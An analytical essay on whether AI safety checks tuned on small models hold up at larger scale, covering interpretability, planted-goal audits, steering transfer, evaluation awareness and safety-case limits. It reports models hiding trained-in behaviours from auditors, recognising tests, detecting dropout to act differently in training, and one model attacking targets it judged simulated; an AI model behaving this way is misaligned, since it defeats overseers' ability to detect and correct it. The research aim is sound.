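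Evidence from bigger models is more discouraging. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues tested circuit analysis on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Venkatesh reports that the standard techniques still worked, but that the researchers only partly understood what the components they found represented. He also cites work from 2025 that found circuits in larger language models are denser and harder to isolate. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it. They warn that this gap may widen as models grow. They also list incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems.

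Part of the difficulty is the amount of computation required. Two layers with 16,000 features each have 256 million possible connections between them, and two with 16 million each have 2.6 × 10^14. Testing each connection separately soon becomes impossible. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this by recording the model's activity once and using a sparse regression to estimate which earlier features predict which later ones. On a benchmark with known circuits, the method was about as accurate as the leading alternatives and much faster, and the researchers used it on models with up to 9 billion parameters.

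The regression achieves this partly by setting weak connections to zero, including real ones with small effects. That is reasonable for explaining a model's usual behaviour, but it could remove a connection that slightly biases the model towards some outcome.

All of these studies start with a chosen task and then look for its circuit. None samples ordinary prompts at random and reports what share have a usable circuit, so they don't show how that share changes with the predictor's size. A laboratory could have good circuits for a hundred tasks in a large predictor and still understand very few of its answers.

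### Predicting interpretability from small models

The clearest direct test of extrapolation comes from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a language model, Steerling-8B, that has to express its predictions through concepts. A module near the end of the network represents each prediction as the sum of three parts:

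1. known concepts, from a library of about 33,000 that have human-readable labels;
2. unknown concepts, which the model learns for itself during training;
3. a residual, which contains whatever is left.

The score of each possible output is then also a sum, so a reader can see exactly how much each concept added to it. Madsen and colleagues trained small versions with computation that ranged over three orders of magnitude and scored them on four metrics. Concept loss measures errors in detecting the known concepts. Concept contribution is the share of the output that comes from known and unknown concepts together. Alignment is a rating from 1 to 5 of how well each known concept's label matches the words it promotes. Independence loss measures how much the known and unknown concepts overlap.

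They fitted curves to the small models and used them to predict the scores of Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. One set of curves used only the total training computation, and another used the number of parameters and the amount of data separately:

| Metric | Predicted from computation | Predicted from parameters and data | Measured at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
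| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Alignment (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

The curves based on computation predicted three of the four metrics closely, and the fourth turned out better than predicted. This is a success because the researchers checked the predictions against measurements of the large model, which could have shown them to be badly wrong. The result also shows that interpretability doesn't have to get worse with size if developers build it into training.

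The match on concept loss is less impressive than it looks, because a module that gave every concept the same low probability would already score about 0.003 if ten of the 33,000 concepts applied to a typical passage. The result for independence loss depends on the choice of curve. The curve that used parameters and data fitted the small models better, but it predicted 0.62, and the large model did much worse than that.

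Independence loss also rose sharply in the last third of the main training run, reaching about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues traced the rise to changes in the training schedule whose effect had not been visible in small-scale experiments. The reported 1.55 was measured after they trained the model on a further 150 billion tokens, partly to fix the problem. If they had stopped at the peak, the score would have been worse than either prediction. A smooth curve through small models can therefore fail to reveal a problem that appears only in a long run, even when the final score looks good.

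None of the four metrics measures the absence of goals. Concept contribution counts the unknown concepts, which nobody has labelled, so a score of 0.88 doesn't mean that people understand 88% of each prediction. The module also comes after most of the network, so it shows which concepts produced an output but not why the earlier layers activated them. If a predictor called a bank merger safe because "strong reserves" and "strict regulation" were active, a reader could not tell whether the evidence had activated those concepts or earlier layers had activated them in order to get the merger approved. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

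### What could fit in the remainder

Suppose researchers explain 90% of a predictor with a billion parameters and 90% of one with a trillion. That leaves 100 million parameters unexplained in the small predictor and 100 billion in the large one, which is 100 times as many as the small predictor has in total. To leave only 100 million unexplained in the large predictor, the researchers would have to explain 99.99% of it. The autoencoder results suggest that even keeping the percentage constant gets harder as networks grow.

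The share of parameters explained is only a stand-in for what matters. The usual measures count activity or performance, not parameters, and one parameter can take part in many computations. Many of the 100 billion unexplained parameters might store obscure facts that have nothing to do with goals. Gross and colleagues suggest counting "unexplained dimensions" instead, which are the numbers still needed to describe a network's behaviour if the explanation is right. For their tiny 8,320-parameter network, a table of every output for every input would need about a billion numbers, and their best explanations reduced this to about 4,000. This is a better measure of what remains unknown, but a tester can't use it to determine whether a goal could fit in the unexplained part.

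Whether the unexplained part of a network could contain a goal depends on the size of the smallest mechanism that could carry one. The Sokoban network plans dozens of moves ahead with 1.29 million parameters. If researchers explain 90% of each predictor, the unexplained part has room for 77 networks of that size in the small predictor and about 77,000 in the large one. To leave too little room for even one, they would have to explain more than 99.87% of the small predictor and 99.99987% of the large one.

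A goal in a large predictor might need much less than this, because the predictor already represents plans and consequences in order to forecast accurately. The predictor would only need a link from a favoured outcome to a lower estimate of harm. If the network describes each token with 10,000 numbers, a link that reads one direction in that space and writes to another takes 20,000 parameters, or 0.000002% of a trillion-parameter network. The link would also be very hard to detect from the variance. If it were active on one token in a million and accounted for 1% of the variance there, it would account for about one part in 100 million of the total.

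Nobody appears to have measured how small a working mechanism of this kind could be. Researchers could train predictors to lean towards a chosen outcome, limit how many parameters training can change, and lower that limit until the lean disappears. Repeating this at several sizes would show whether the minimum grows with the network. If it stays near 20,000 parameters, explaining a fixed percentage of a network becomes weaker evidence against such a mechanism as networks grow. Similarly, chemists who test water for a poison report the smallest concentration their test would detect, because water can be unsafe to drink even when most of its contents have been identified.

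A tester could also examine the remainder without understanding it. Gao and colleagues' substitution removes everything an autoencoder fails to capture, so a tester could make the same substitution in a predictor and then ask it questions about harm. Most answers would change a little because the copy is imperfect, but if the estimates of harm rose consistently, something in the remainder had been lowering them. This test works on a predictor of any size and doesn't require knowing the correct answers, though it would miss a mechanism that stays inactive on the questions asked or one that the autoencoder copies.

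## Whether checks tuned on small models work on large ones

According to premise 4 of the argument from small networks to large ones, a check would still detect a goal if one appeared in a large predictor. Testing this directly would mean running the check on large predictors that have goals, but nobody appears to have a confirmed example. Researchers instead plant hidden behaviours in large language models and count how often an auditor who doesn't know what was planted finds them.

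### Audits with a known answer

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 planted-goal models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some resemble goals, such as steering conversations so that the user becomes emotionally attached. Others are closer to habits, such as growing much more cheerful as a conversation goes on. The procedure had five steps:

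1. The researchers planted the behaviour. Half of the models trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half trained on 40,000 invented documents that describe a model with the behaviour.
2. They trained every model not to admit to the behaviour. One method used only examples of answers that reveal nothing, while a stricter one also penalised confessions.
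3. They put each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring the behaviour out, to confirm that it was still there.
4. An investigator, which was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned the model, usually with the help of one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.
5. The audit counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

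The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits using conversation alone and in 58% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that examine internal activity did less well. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, although they raised successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 for one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation.

Changing the training recipe alone more than halved the catch rate. Averaged over all tools, the rate was 51.3% for models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confessions, but 22.2% for models that learned from demonstrations and had the stricter training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours and the same base model. If the investigator also gave false alarms on 5% of clean models, a clean result would have a force of about 2 in the first group and 1.2 in the second.

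The best choice of tool changed too. The text-continuation tool found 86.6% of the behaviours in the first group, but in the second, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse than plain conversation. A laboratory that had picked its tools using the first group would have greatly overestimated how well they would work on the second. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which recipe best approximates a future frontier model, so they advise testing tools on models made with many different recipes.

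All these models may be easier to audit than one whose goal arose on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work showing that training on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a network, whereas a goal developed over a long training run might be spread more widely. This adds to Smith and colleagues' worry that a planted behaviour may be only a reflex.

The benchmark also gives no false-alarm rate, because every model in it has something to find and the investigator can be wrong nine times out of ten without penalty. This matters in practice because when the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often claimed faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%.

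Human auditors have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported a similar exercise that tested ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform. Conversation alone was not enough to detect them.

None of these results shows how well a check keeps working as models grow. Sheshadri and colleagues also planted their behaviours in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, but their main audits use the 70B Llama. Even auditing both would not isolate the effect of size, because the models come from different families. To test premise 4 directly, researchers could plant goals in several sizes of one family, using several recipes, then tune the check on the smallest models and apply it unchanged to the larger ones. If the check caught 59 out of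 59 goals in the largest size, they could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of goals planted in the same way.

### Small models as stand-ins

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about what small models can offer. In *Position*, they propose that any laboratory releasing a frontier model should also have to release a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have a similar architecture and 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. It would train on the same data with the same objectives, then learn to imitate the large model's outputs (distillation). They estimate that an 8B analog would cost about $93,000, or roughly 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget. Outside researchers could develop safety methods on the analog, and the laboratory could apply them to the original.

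The plan depends on methods carrying over, and the most concrete evidence for this concerns steering directions. A steering direction is a list of numbers that researchers add to a network's internal activity to make some behaviour more or less likely. To find one, they typically record the activity while the network processes examples with and without the behaviour, and subtract one average from the other. A larger network usually represents each token with a longer list of numbers, so the direction needs translating:

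v_large = A × v_small,

where A is the matrix that best converts the small network's representations into the large one's.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted such a matrix to 100,000 tokens. They used it to transfer directions for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and a survival instinct, from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version. They measured how steering with these directions changed the 8B model's choice between two answers. In most cases, the transferred directions had effects similar to those of the 8B model's own directions. Directions for toxic language also transferred between sizes of the older GPT-2.

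Upadhyay and colleagues put this more strongly, writing that the carried directions reproduce the full response curves and that the geometry of the vocabulary is almost the same from 1B to 70B. But Lee and colleagues tested steering in Llama only up to 8B, and found low similarity between models of different sizes in a third family, Gemma 2.

The proposal's other main example is work by Oozeer, who co-wrote the proposal, and colleagues. They planted a triggered behaviour in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and found a direction that suppressed it. Upadhyay and colleagues report that the transferred direction cut the behaviour from nearly 100% of triggered cases to less than 5% in both a 1.5B Qwen and a 3B Llama, which belongs to a different model family. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) had already transferred a learned form of steering from GPT2-large to models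 with up to 6 billion parameters.

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested a much larger jump in model size. He found a direction in the 1.7B version of Qwen3 that makes the model recheck its reasoning less often, and translated it for use in versions with up to 235 billion parameters. The translated direction shortened the larger models' answers to 400 mathematics questions by 30% to 35%. Random directions translated the same way made the answers longer, so the translation alone can't explain the result.

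| Work | From | Largest target | Ratio of sizes | Same family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, Llama tests | 1B and 3B | 8B | Up to 8 | Yes |
| Oozeer and colleagues | 0.5B | 3B | 6 | No |
| *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* | About 0.8B | 6B | About 8 | No |
| Vitenko | 1.7B | 235B | 138 | Yes |
| The analog proposal | 0.5% to 5% of full size | Full size | 20 to 200 | Yes |

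Only Vitenko's test covers a ratio in the range the proposal would need, but his largest model uses only about 22 billion of its parameters per token. He also had to tune the steering strength separately for each model.

The carried-over direction lowered the larger models' accuracy more on hard problems than on easy ones. On the 400 easier questions, which these models nearly always answered correctly without it, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On 128 competition problems, it fell by 3.2 to 5.6 points. A laboratory that tested the direction only on easier questions would have underestimated how much it harms a large model's reasoning.

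### Steering a model is easier than reading it

Vitenko also tested whether a tool trained to read a small model could read larger ones. One network in the tool describes a model's internal activity in words, and a second rebuilds the activity from the description. On ordinary text, the rebuilt activity explained 63% of the variance in the 1.7B model he trained the tool on, but only 33% in the 8B model and 39% in the 30B one. Translating the larger models' activity without putting it into words preserved 58% and 69% of the variance, so most of the loss came from the descriptions.

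A second test is more relevant to hidden goals. Vitenko gave the 1.7B model and a larger one (8B or 30B) the same text and picked about 960 points where they might start to doubt their reasoning. The models differed in how likely they were to do so. If the tool could read the larger model, its descriptions should have reflected this difference, but their correlation with it was only 0.09 to 0.19 for the 8B model and 0.07 to 0.12 for the 30B one. The descriptions mostly concerned the text that both models had read. Missing the difference matters in a search for goals, because the worry is that the larger model computes something the small one doesn't.

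A direction carried over from a small model can steer a large one successfully and still be a poor detector. Suppose it points 60 degrees away from the correct direction in the large model, so that only half of its length is useful. Doubling the steering strength restores the full effect, though it also pushes the model further in irrelevant directions. A detector can't make up for the error this way, because amplifying the signal amplifies the noise equally. If the correct direction catches 95% of cases with 5% false alarms, and the noise is equal in all directions, the carried-over direction catches only 50% at the same false-alarm rate.

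Steering experiments also start with a behaviour that researchers can already recognise. They need examples of the behaviour to find its direction, and they know the direction has carried over to another model when they see the behaviour change. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise starts with a known behaviour, self-checking, and transfers a probe direction for it from a specialised model to a general one with 14 billion parameters. A tester looking for an unknown goal has no examples from which to compute a direction and no agreed sign of success.

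Even for a known behaviour, steering doesn't show how the large model produces that behaviour when it isn't steered. Someone can make a driver stop by stepping into the road, but this reveals little about why the driver stops at other times. A large predictor might respond to a "favour the bank merger" direction carried over from a small model, yet use a different mechanism when it favours mergers without steering.

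Analog models could help with some of this. Since distillation copies the large model's outputs, an unwanted trait that often affects those outputs may well carry over to the analog, as blackmail did in Engels and Nanda's experiments. Researchers could then study the trait with less compute. But if a goal affected one answer in a million, ten million training answers would contain only about ten examples of it, and the analog would probably not learn it. Upadhyay and colleagues also intend analogs to lack some of the original's abilities, which makes them safer to release. An analog may therefore also lack any goal that depends on those abilities.

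### Models that recognise tests

A check can also lose accuracy because a large model recognises that someone is testing it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) measured this in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers built a probe for each layer by comparing internal activity on prompts about being tested and prompts about ordinary use. They then used the probes to separate test prompts from ordinary ones in another dataset. Each model's best probe generally did better in larger models, and the researchers fitted a power law to the trend.

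They excluded Qwen models, which did not follow the trend and which they suspected of having trained on test material. The 27B version of Gemma 3 was also an outlier. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen, looked for signs of memorised test questions and found none. He also tested more sizes within a family, and the power law disappeared. In this table, the probe's score is the chance that it correctly tells a random test prompt from a random ordinary one, so 50% is guessing:

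| Model | Probe's score | Position of the best layer (0% = first, 100% = last) | Model's own accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 71% | 33% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 79% | 97% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 69% | 56% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 73% | 3% | 59% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 76% | 89% | 77% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 66% | 98% | 61% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 59% | 30% | 51% |

The best layer to probe in a small model may be the wrong one in a large model. The last layers work best in the 3B Qwen, but the best layer in the 32B Qwen is near the opposite end. As with the stored rhymes, a model also may not use the information a probe can read. The 3B Qwen has the strongest signal of the four Qwen models shown, yet its answers were no better than guesses.

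These results make it hard to predict from small models whether large models will recognize tests, but they are weak evidence that large models don't. In its December 2026 post on monitoring, UK AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases in which a model not only internally treated a situation as a test, but this also affected a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company found such cases in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. He objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

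Without that information, good behaviour is hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic agreed Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, this weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often justified attacks by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The researchers recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence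 of misalignment even if the model appears to think it is in a simulation.

### Signs of a test inside the network

Testers often try to solve this problem by making their questions look more realistic. This may not be enough, because a model can also pick up clues from its own internal activity. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) studied this at LawZero in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, using eight models of 8 to 36 billion parameters. They showed each model two sentences and disturbed its internal activity on one of them, either by setting a random share of the numbers in that activity to zero (dropout) or by adding random noise to all of them. Then they asked the model which sentence the disturbance had been applied to.

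Once the disturbance was strong enough, all eight models could tell which of two sentences had been disturbed at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. They could still answer unrelated questions about the two sentences, so the disturbance was not simply drawing them to the disturbed one. Two models also showed some ability to name the kind of disturbance. Qwen3-32B, choosing between "masking" and "jitter", identified strong noise correctly 86.7% of the time. The smaller Qwen3-14B could locate a disturbance perfectly but did not show the same steady improvement in naming it as the strength increased.

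Some developers use dropout during training and switch it off afterwards. A model that could detect dropout would have evidence that it was in training, whatever the prompt looked like. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that such a model might have an incentive to give the expected answer in training, to avoid an update that would change it, and a different answer in use. They did not observe a model doing this. Developers can remove this clue by training without dropout, as many now do.

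The result also matters for internal checks. Switching features off, amplifying them and replacing a layer's activity with an autoencoder's copy all disturb the network in ways a large predictor might be able to detect. A probe that only reads the activity changes nothing the predictor could detect. For causal experiments on large networks, testers could add harmless disturbances of similar strength while the network answers some control questions, and see whether these alone change the answers.

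### Whether a goal-free predictor would behave differently

A defender of predictors could reply that test recognition doesn't matter if the predictor has no goals. Such a predictor may still recognise tests, since accurate prediction depends on many details of the context. But nothing selects its answers for their effects, so it has no incentive to change them during a test.

A tester can't dismiss the problem of predictors recognising tests by saying that the predictor is goal-free, because that is what the check is meant to establish. Predictors with goals are the most likely to answer differently when they recognise a test, so recognition lowers the catch rate for the predictors the check is meant to catch. If nine in ten goal-directed predictors passed because they recognised the test, a check that caught 95% of the rest would catch only 9.5% of all goal-directed predictors.

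A stronger argument for the defender is that the Scientist AI's training would not reward its predictor for passing tests, whereas most of the language models in these studies have had reinforcement learning. There is therefore less reason to expect the predictor to treat tests specially. But this is a reason to trust the training procedure rather than the check. If a goal arose despite the training, passing tests would help with almost any goal, even if passing had never been rewarded, so the check would be least reliable when the tester most needed it.

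Testers can look for the difference directly, much as in the test with the reservoir manager, by asking the same question in contexts that vary in how much they resemble a test and comparing the answers. They don't need an answer key, but they do need some contexts that the predictor takes for real use. If a predictor suspected a test as often as the pre-release Mythos 5.2 did, it would take only about 40 of 1,000 questions for real use. If a lean appeared in one of every fifty such questions, testers would then miss it 45% of the time.

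The Scientist AI's predictor has an advantage over an agent. Because it is stateless, a tester can give it the same input as a real customer by copying the customer's question and context exactly. If the network also runs in the same way, with no disturbance to its activity, it cannot distinguish the copy from the original. A laboratory could collect real questions, run them through the predictor and examine the answers before releasing any. The laboratory would still not know the correct answers, but it could compare the harm estimates with those of separately trained predictors and investigate any that were consistently lower.

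## Stating the range of scale that a safety argument covers

None of these checks comes with evidence that it works at every scale, so a laboratory that relies on one should state the scales at which it tested the check, just as engineers who have tested a bridge with 20-tonne lorries post a weight limit. The natural place to state this is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

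A safety argument about a predictor needs separate limits for size, hypothesis space and test-time computation, because each can grow while the others stay the same. Together, these limits define the validated range, which is the set of values at which testers have compared a check's results with known answers.

### What the limits have to cover

The laboratory should report network size as both the number of parameters and the training computation. Two networks with eight billion parameters can differ tenfold in how much data they were trained on, and the one trained on more data may have abilities the other lacks.

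Test-time computation includes the number of attempts as well as the length of the reasoning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that developers have reported cybersecurity tests with flexible token limits and weapons tests that allow five attempts per question. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and is almost certain to in a hundred, so a claim that it "can't" do the task means little without the number of attempts.

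The limit on written tokens also has to fall as networks get deeper. If the laboratory tested a 40-layer network with 10,000 tokens, a 50-layer successor would do the same amount of step-by-step computation in 8,000 tokens.

The hypothesis space is the hardest of the three to limit, because nobody sets it directly in a neural network. The laboratory can at least describe the largest artificial worlds for which it knew the exact posterior. If those worlds had 20 yes-or-no variables, questions about elections or new drugs would be outside the validated range, even for the same network with the same reasoning budget.

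Testing network size, reasoning time and the richness of the world separately doesn't cover them in combination. Suppose a laboratory chooses four values for each. Varying one quantity at a time, with the other two at their smallest values, takes 10 tests, but there are 64 combinations. None of the 10 tests covers a large network that reasons for a long time about a rich world, which is the combination customers will want. If the laboratory can run only a few more tests, it should start with that combination.

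Some changes don't appear in any of these numbers. Regulators often start with training computation, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an initial way to pick out models for closer evaluation, and calls even measured capability an imperfect proxy for risk. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers had focused their reinforcement learning. It found no similar speedup on a test outside those areas, though it had little data from before the change. A new training method can therefore alter some abilities much more than others, and the amount of computation doesn't show which.

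A change to a predictor's training or architecture could matter more than a tenfold increase in its size. Fine-tuning on customer ratings takes little computation, but it would reward answers for their effects. Replacing an ordinary transformer with a looped one could move long chains of reasoning out of the text and into the network. A safety case should therefore name the architecture and every stage of training, and call for repeating the tests if either changes.

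### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. They reasoned that a scheming model would need both a top human's level of stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

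*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people outside the company, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. The reviewers praised the case for its clear central claim and its unusual openness about possible weaknesses, but found large gaps in its scope.

One gap in the safety case was that it did not establish how long it would stay valid. According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of capability. If a model stays below the threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the dangerous level. But situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth make a model more useful, so the company is trying to build capabilities that would undermine its argument. Barrett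 and colleagues therefore want the safety case to include a sub-argument explaining what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

This criticism seems right, and a version of it applies to predictors. A safety case based on the absence of goals need not weaken with every improvement in the model, as one based on inability does. But small predictors may lack goals partly because they can't model their developers or plan very far ahead, and developers will want to remove both limits to get better forecasts. Any part of the evidence that depends on such limits needs an expiry condition too.

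The reviewers also could not tell whether "the model" meant the network alone or included its scaffold, long-term memory and tools, or whether the "internal deployment" covered by the case meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. For a predictor, not specifying whether the scaffold is included would leave the amount of test-time computation undefined, since a scaffold can call the same network once or ten thousand times.

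Barrett and colleagues judged the test results to be moderate evidence that the model lacked the abilities on the tasks used, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in deployment. They also disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and caused losses of over $460 million, without any concealment. Stating a precise range of scale would not have fixed that premise, since a range helps only if the argument within it is sound.

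### When developers have to test again

Developers and regulators already have rules for deciding when evidence about one model covers another. They concern dangerous abilities rather than goals, but a laboratory could adapt them:

| Rule | When earlier evidence still counts | What it assumes about change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | The new model is less than 4 times ahead in effective compute, and less than six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements have accumulated | No dangerous level lies within one such step of a model that passed |
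| Google DeepMind, alert thresholds | The last model tested was below the alert threshold, and the next regular test is not yet due | Abilities grow by less than the gap between the two thresholds |
| EU Code of Practice | The new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an approved one | A dangerous change would show up in benchmark scores, risk scenarios or known differences |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A developer's argument covers the new model | Whatever the argument states |

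The oldest of these rules is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). It compared a new model with the last comprehensively assessed model on two measures. The first was effective compute, which combines training computation with improvements in efficiency, so a model that uses twice the computation twice as efficiently has four times the effective compute. The second was improvement made after training, which Anthropic counted in calendar months because it had no metric for it. A model that stayed below the limits on both measures needed no further testing.

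Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead asks for strong arguments that particular harms won't happen, because the company could not specify in advance which evaluations would settle the matter. It also allows that one analysis might cover a broad category of models. This suits the proof about dangerous predictors, which applies to networks of any size, but the limits of the category then matter a great deal, because "predictors trained by this method" could include a network a million times larger than any the laboratory had tested.

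The European Union's voluntary code for the most advanced general-purpose models has the most detailed rule. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer does not foresee a materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question.
2. The model scores no higher on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to that harm. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
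3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards, and no other reason, that would materially raise the risk.

A model that qualifies is exempt from some requirements, including evaluation by outside experts. The rule works best for a smaller or weaker version of an approved model. It would rarely help a laboratory scaling up a predictor, since the larger predictor should score higher.

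Meeting the benchmark condition is also little evidence about whether a predictor has goals. A predictor could acquire a slight lean towards some outcome while its scores stayed the same or fell. The third condition would exclude that predictor only if the developer knew about the lean or had reason to suspect it, and the developer would need a working check to know.

### How much can change in six months

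METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow by a factor of about 3.2 in six months (2^(6/3.6)).

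The older trend was slower. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes it as slightly less than two doublings a year from 2019 to 2025, or roughly one every seven months:

| Time between tests | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 3.6 months | Highest safe alert threshold at the faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 56% of the dangerous level |
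| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 31% |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times | 10% |

Suppose a company considers a horizon of 100 hours dangerous, tests every six months and sets its alert threshold at 50 hours. At the older rate, if a model passed with a horizon of 49 hours, its successor at the next test would reach about 89 hours. That is still below 100, so the assumption behind the alert threshold would hold. At the current rate, the successor would reach about 156 hours, and the company could have been using a dangerous model for more than two months.

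Under the European Commission's code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Horizons grow by about 19% in those four weeks, so a safety margin has to cover the testing period as well as the interval between tests.

The doubling time is fairly well established. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of that size would put the six-month factor between 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons themselves are much less certain, because an error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

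For individual models the range can be even wider. Cotra, who works at METR, estimates about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). The top of that interval is 12.5 times the bottom, a gap equal to 13 months of progress at the current rate. Testing every six months can't provide much protection if the measurement alone is uncertain by more than a year.

Average growth in the time horizon also hides uneven steps between releases. Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with an estimate 2.4 times as long, where the current trend would predict 1.6 times. Equal proportional increases in the horizon also aren't equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going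 from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

All this is about software tasks, and nobody has shown that a predictor's planning, or its ability to recognise tests, grows at the same rate. For a predictor, the horizons are mainly useful for measuring how much more change now happens in a fixed period. METR studied this at one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

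Under Anthropic's current policy, such a doubling is a threshold for stronger safeguards if automating AI research plausibly caused much of it. In November 2026 the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already met it.

An example in Anthropic's policy shows how doubling the rate of progress affects testing rules. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubling that rate means it grows 81-fold. A rule that requires a new assessment after each fourfold increase would then trigger one every 3.8 months instead of every 7.6. With a six-month limit, assessments would be no more frequent, so each interval would cover a ninefold increase instead of a threefold one. A safety case for predictors should therefore state its limits in terms of scale and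 use a date only as a backstop.

### A claim for a predictor

Here is how a laboratory might state the range of its safety case. All the numbers are invented:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | In artificial worlds, reversing what an answer would bring about changes the estimate of harm by less than 0.5 percentage points |
| Sizes tested | 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with the training data doubled each time |
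| Record of the check | At 8 billion parameters, it caught 59 of 59 planted goals, from several training recipes |
| Hypothesis space | Worlds with up to 20 yes-or-no variables, some with a planted agent hypothesis |
| Reasoning budget | Up to 10,000 tokens and 100 sets of Explainer statements per question, tested at 8 billion parameters |
| Largest permitted step | One predictor with up to 4 times the training computation, whose answers nobody uses until it has passed the same tests |
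| Warning signs | Planning features start to affect estimates of harm; answers differ between test-like and real contexts; replacing the unexplained part of the network's activity raises the estimates |
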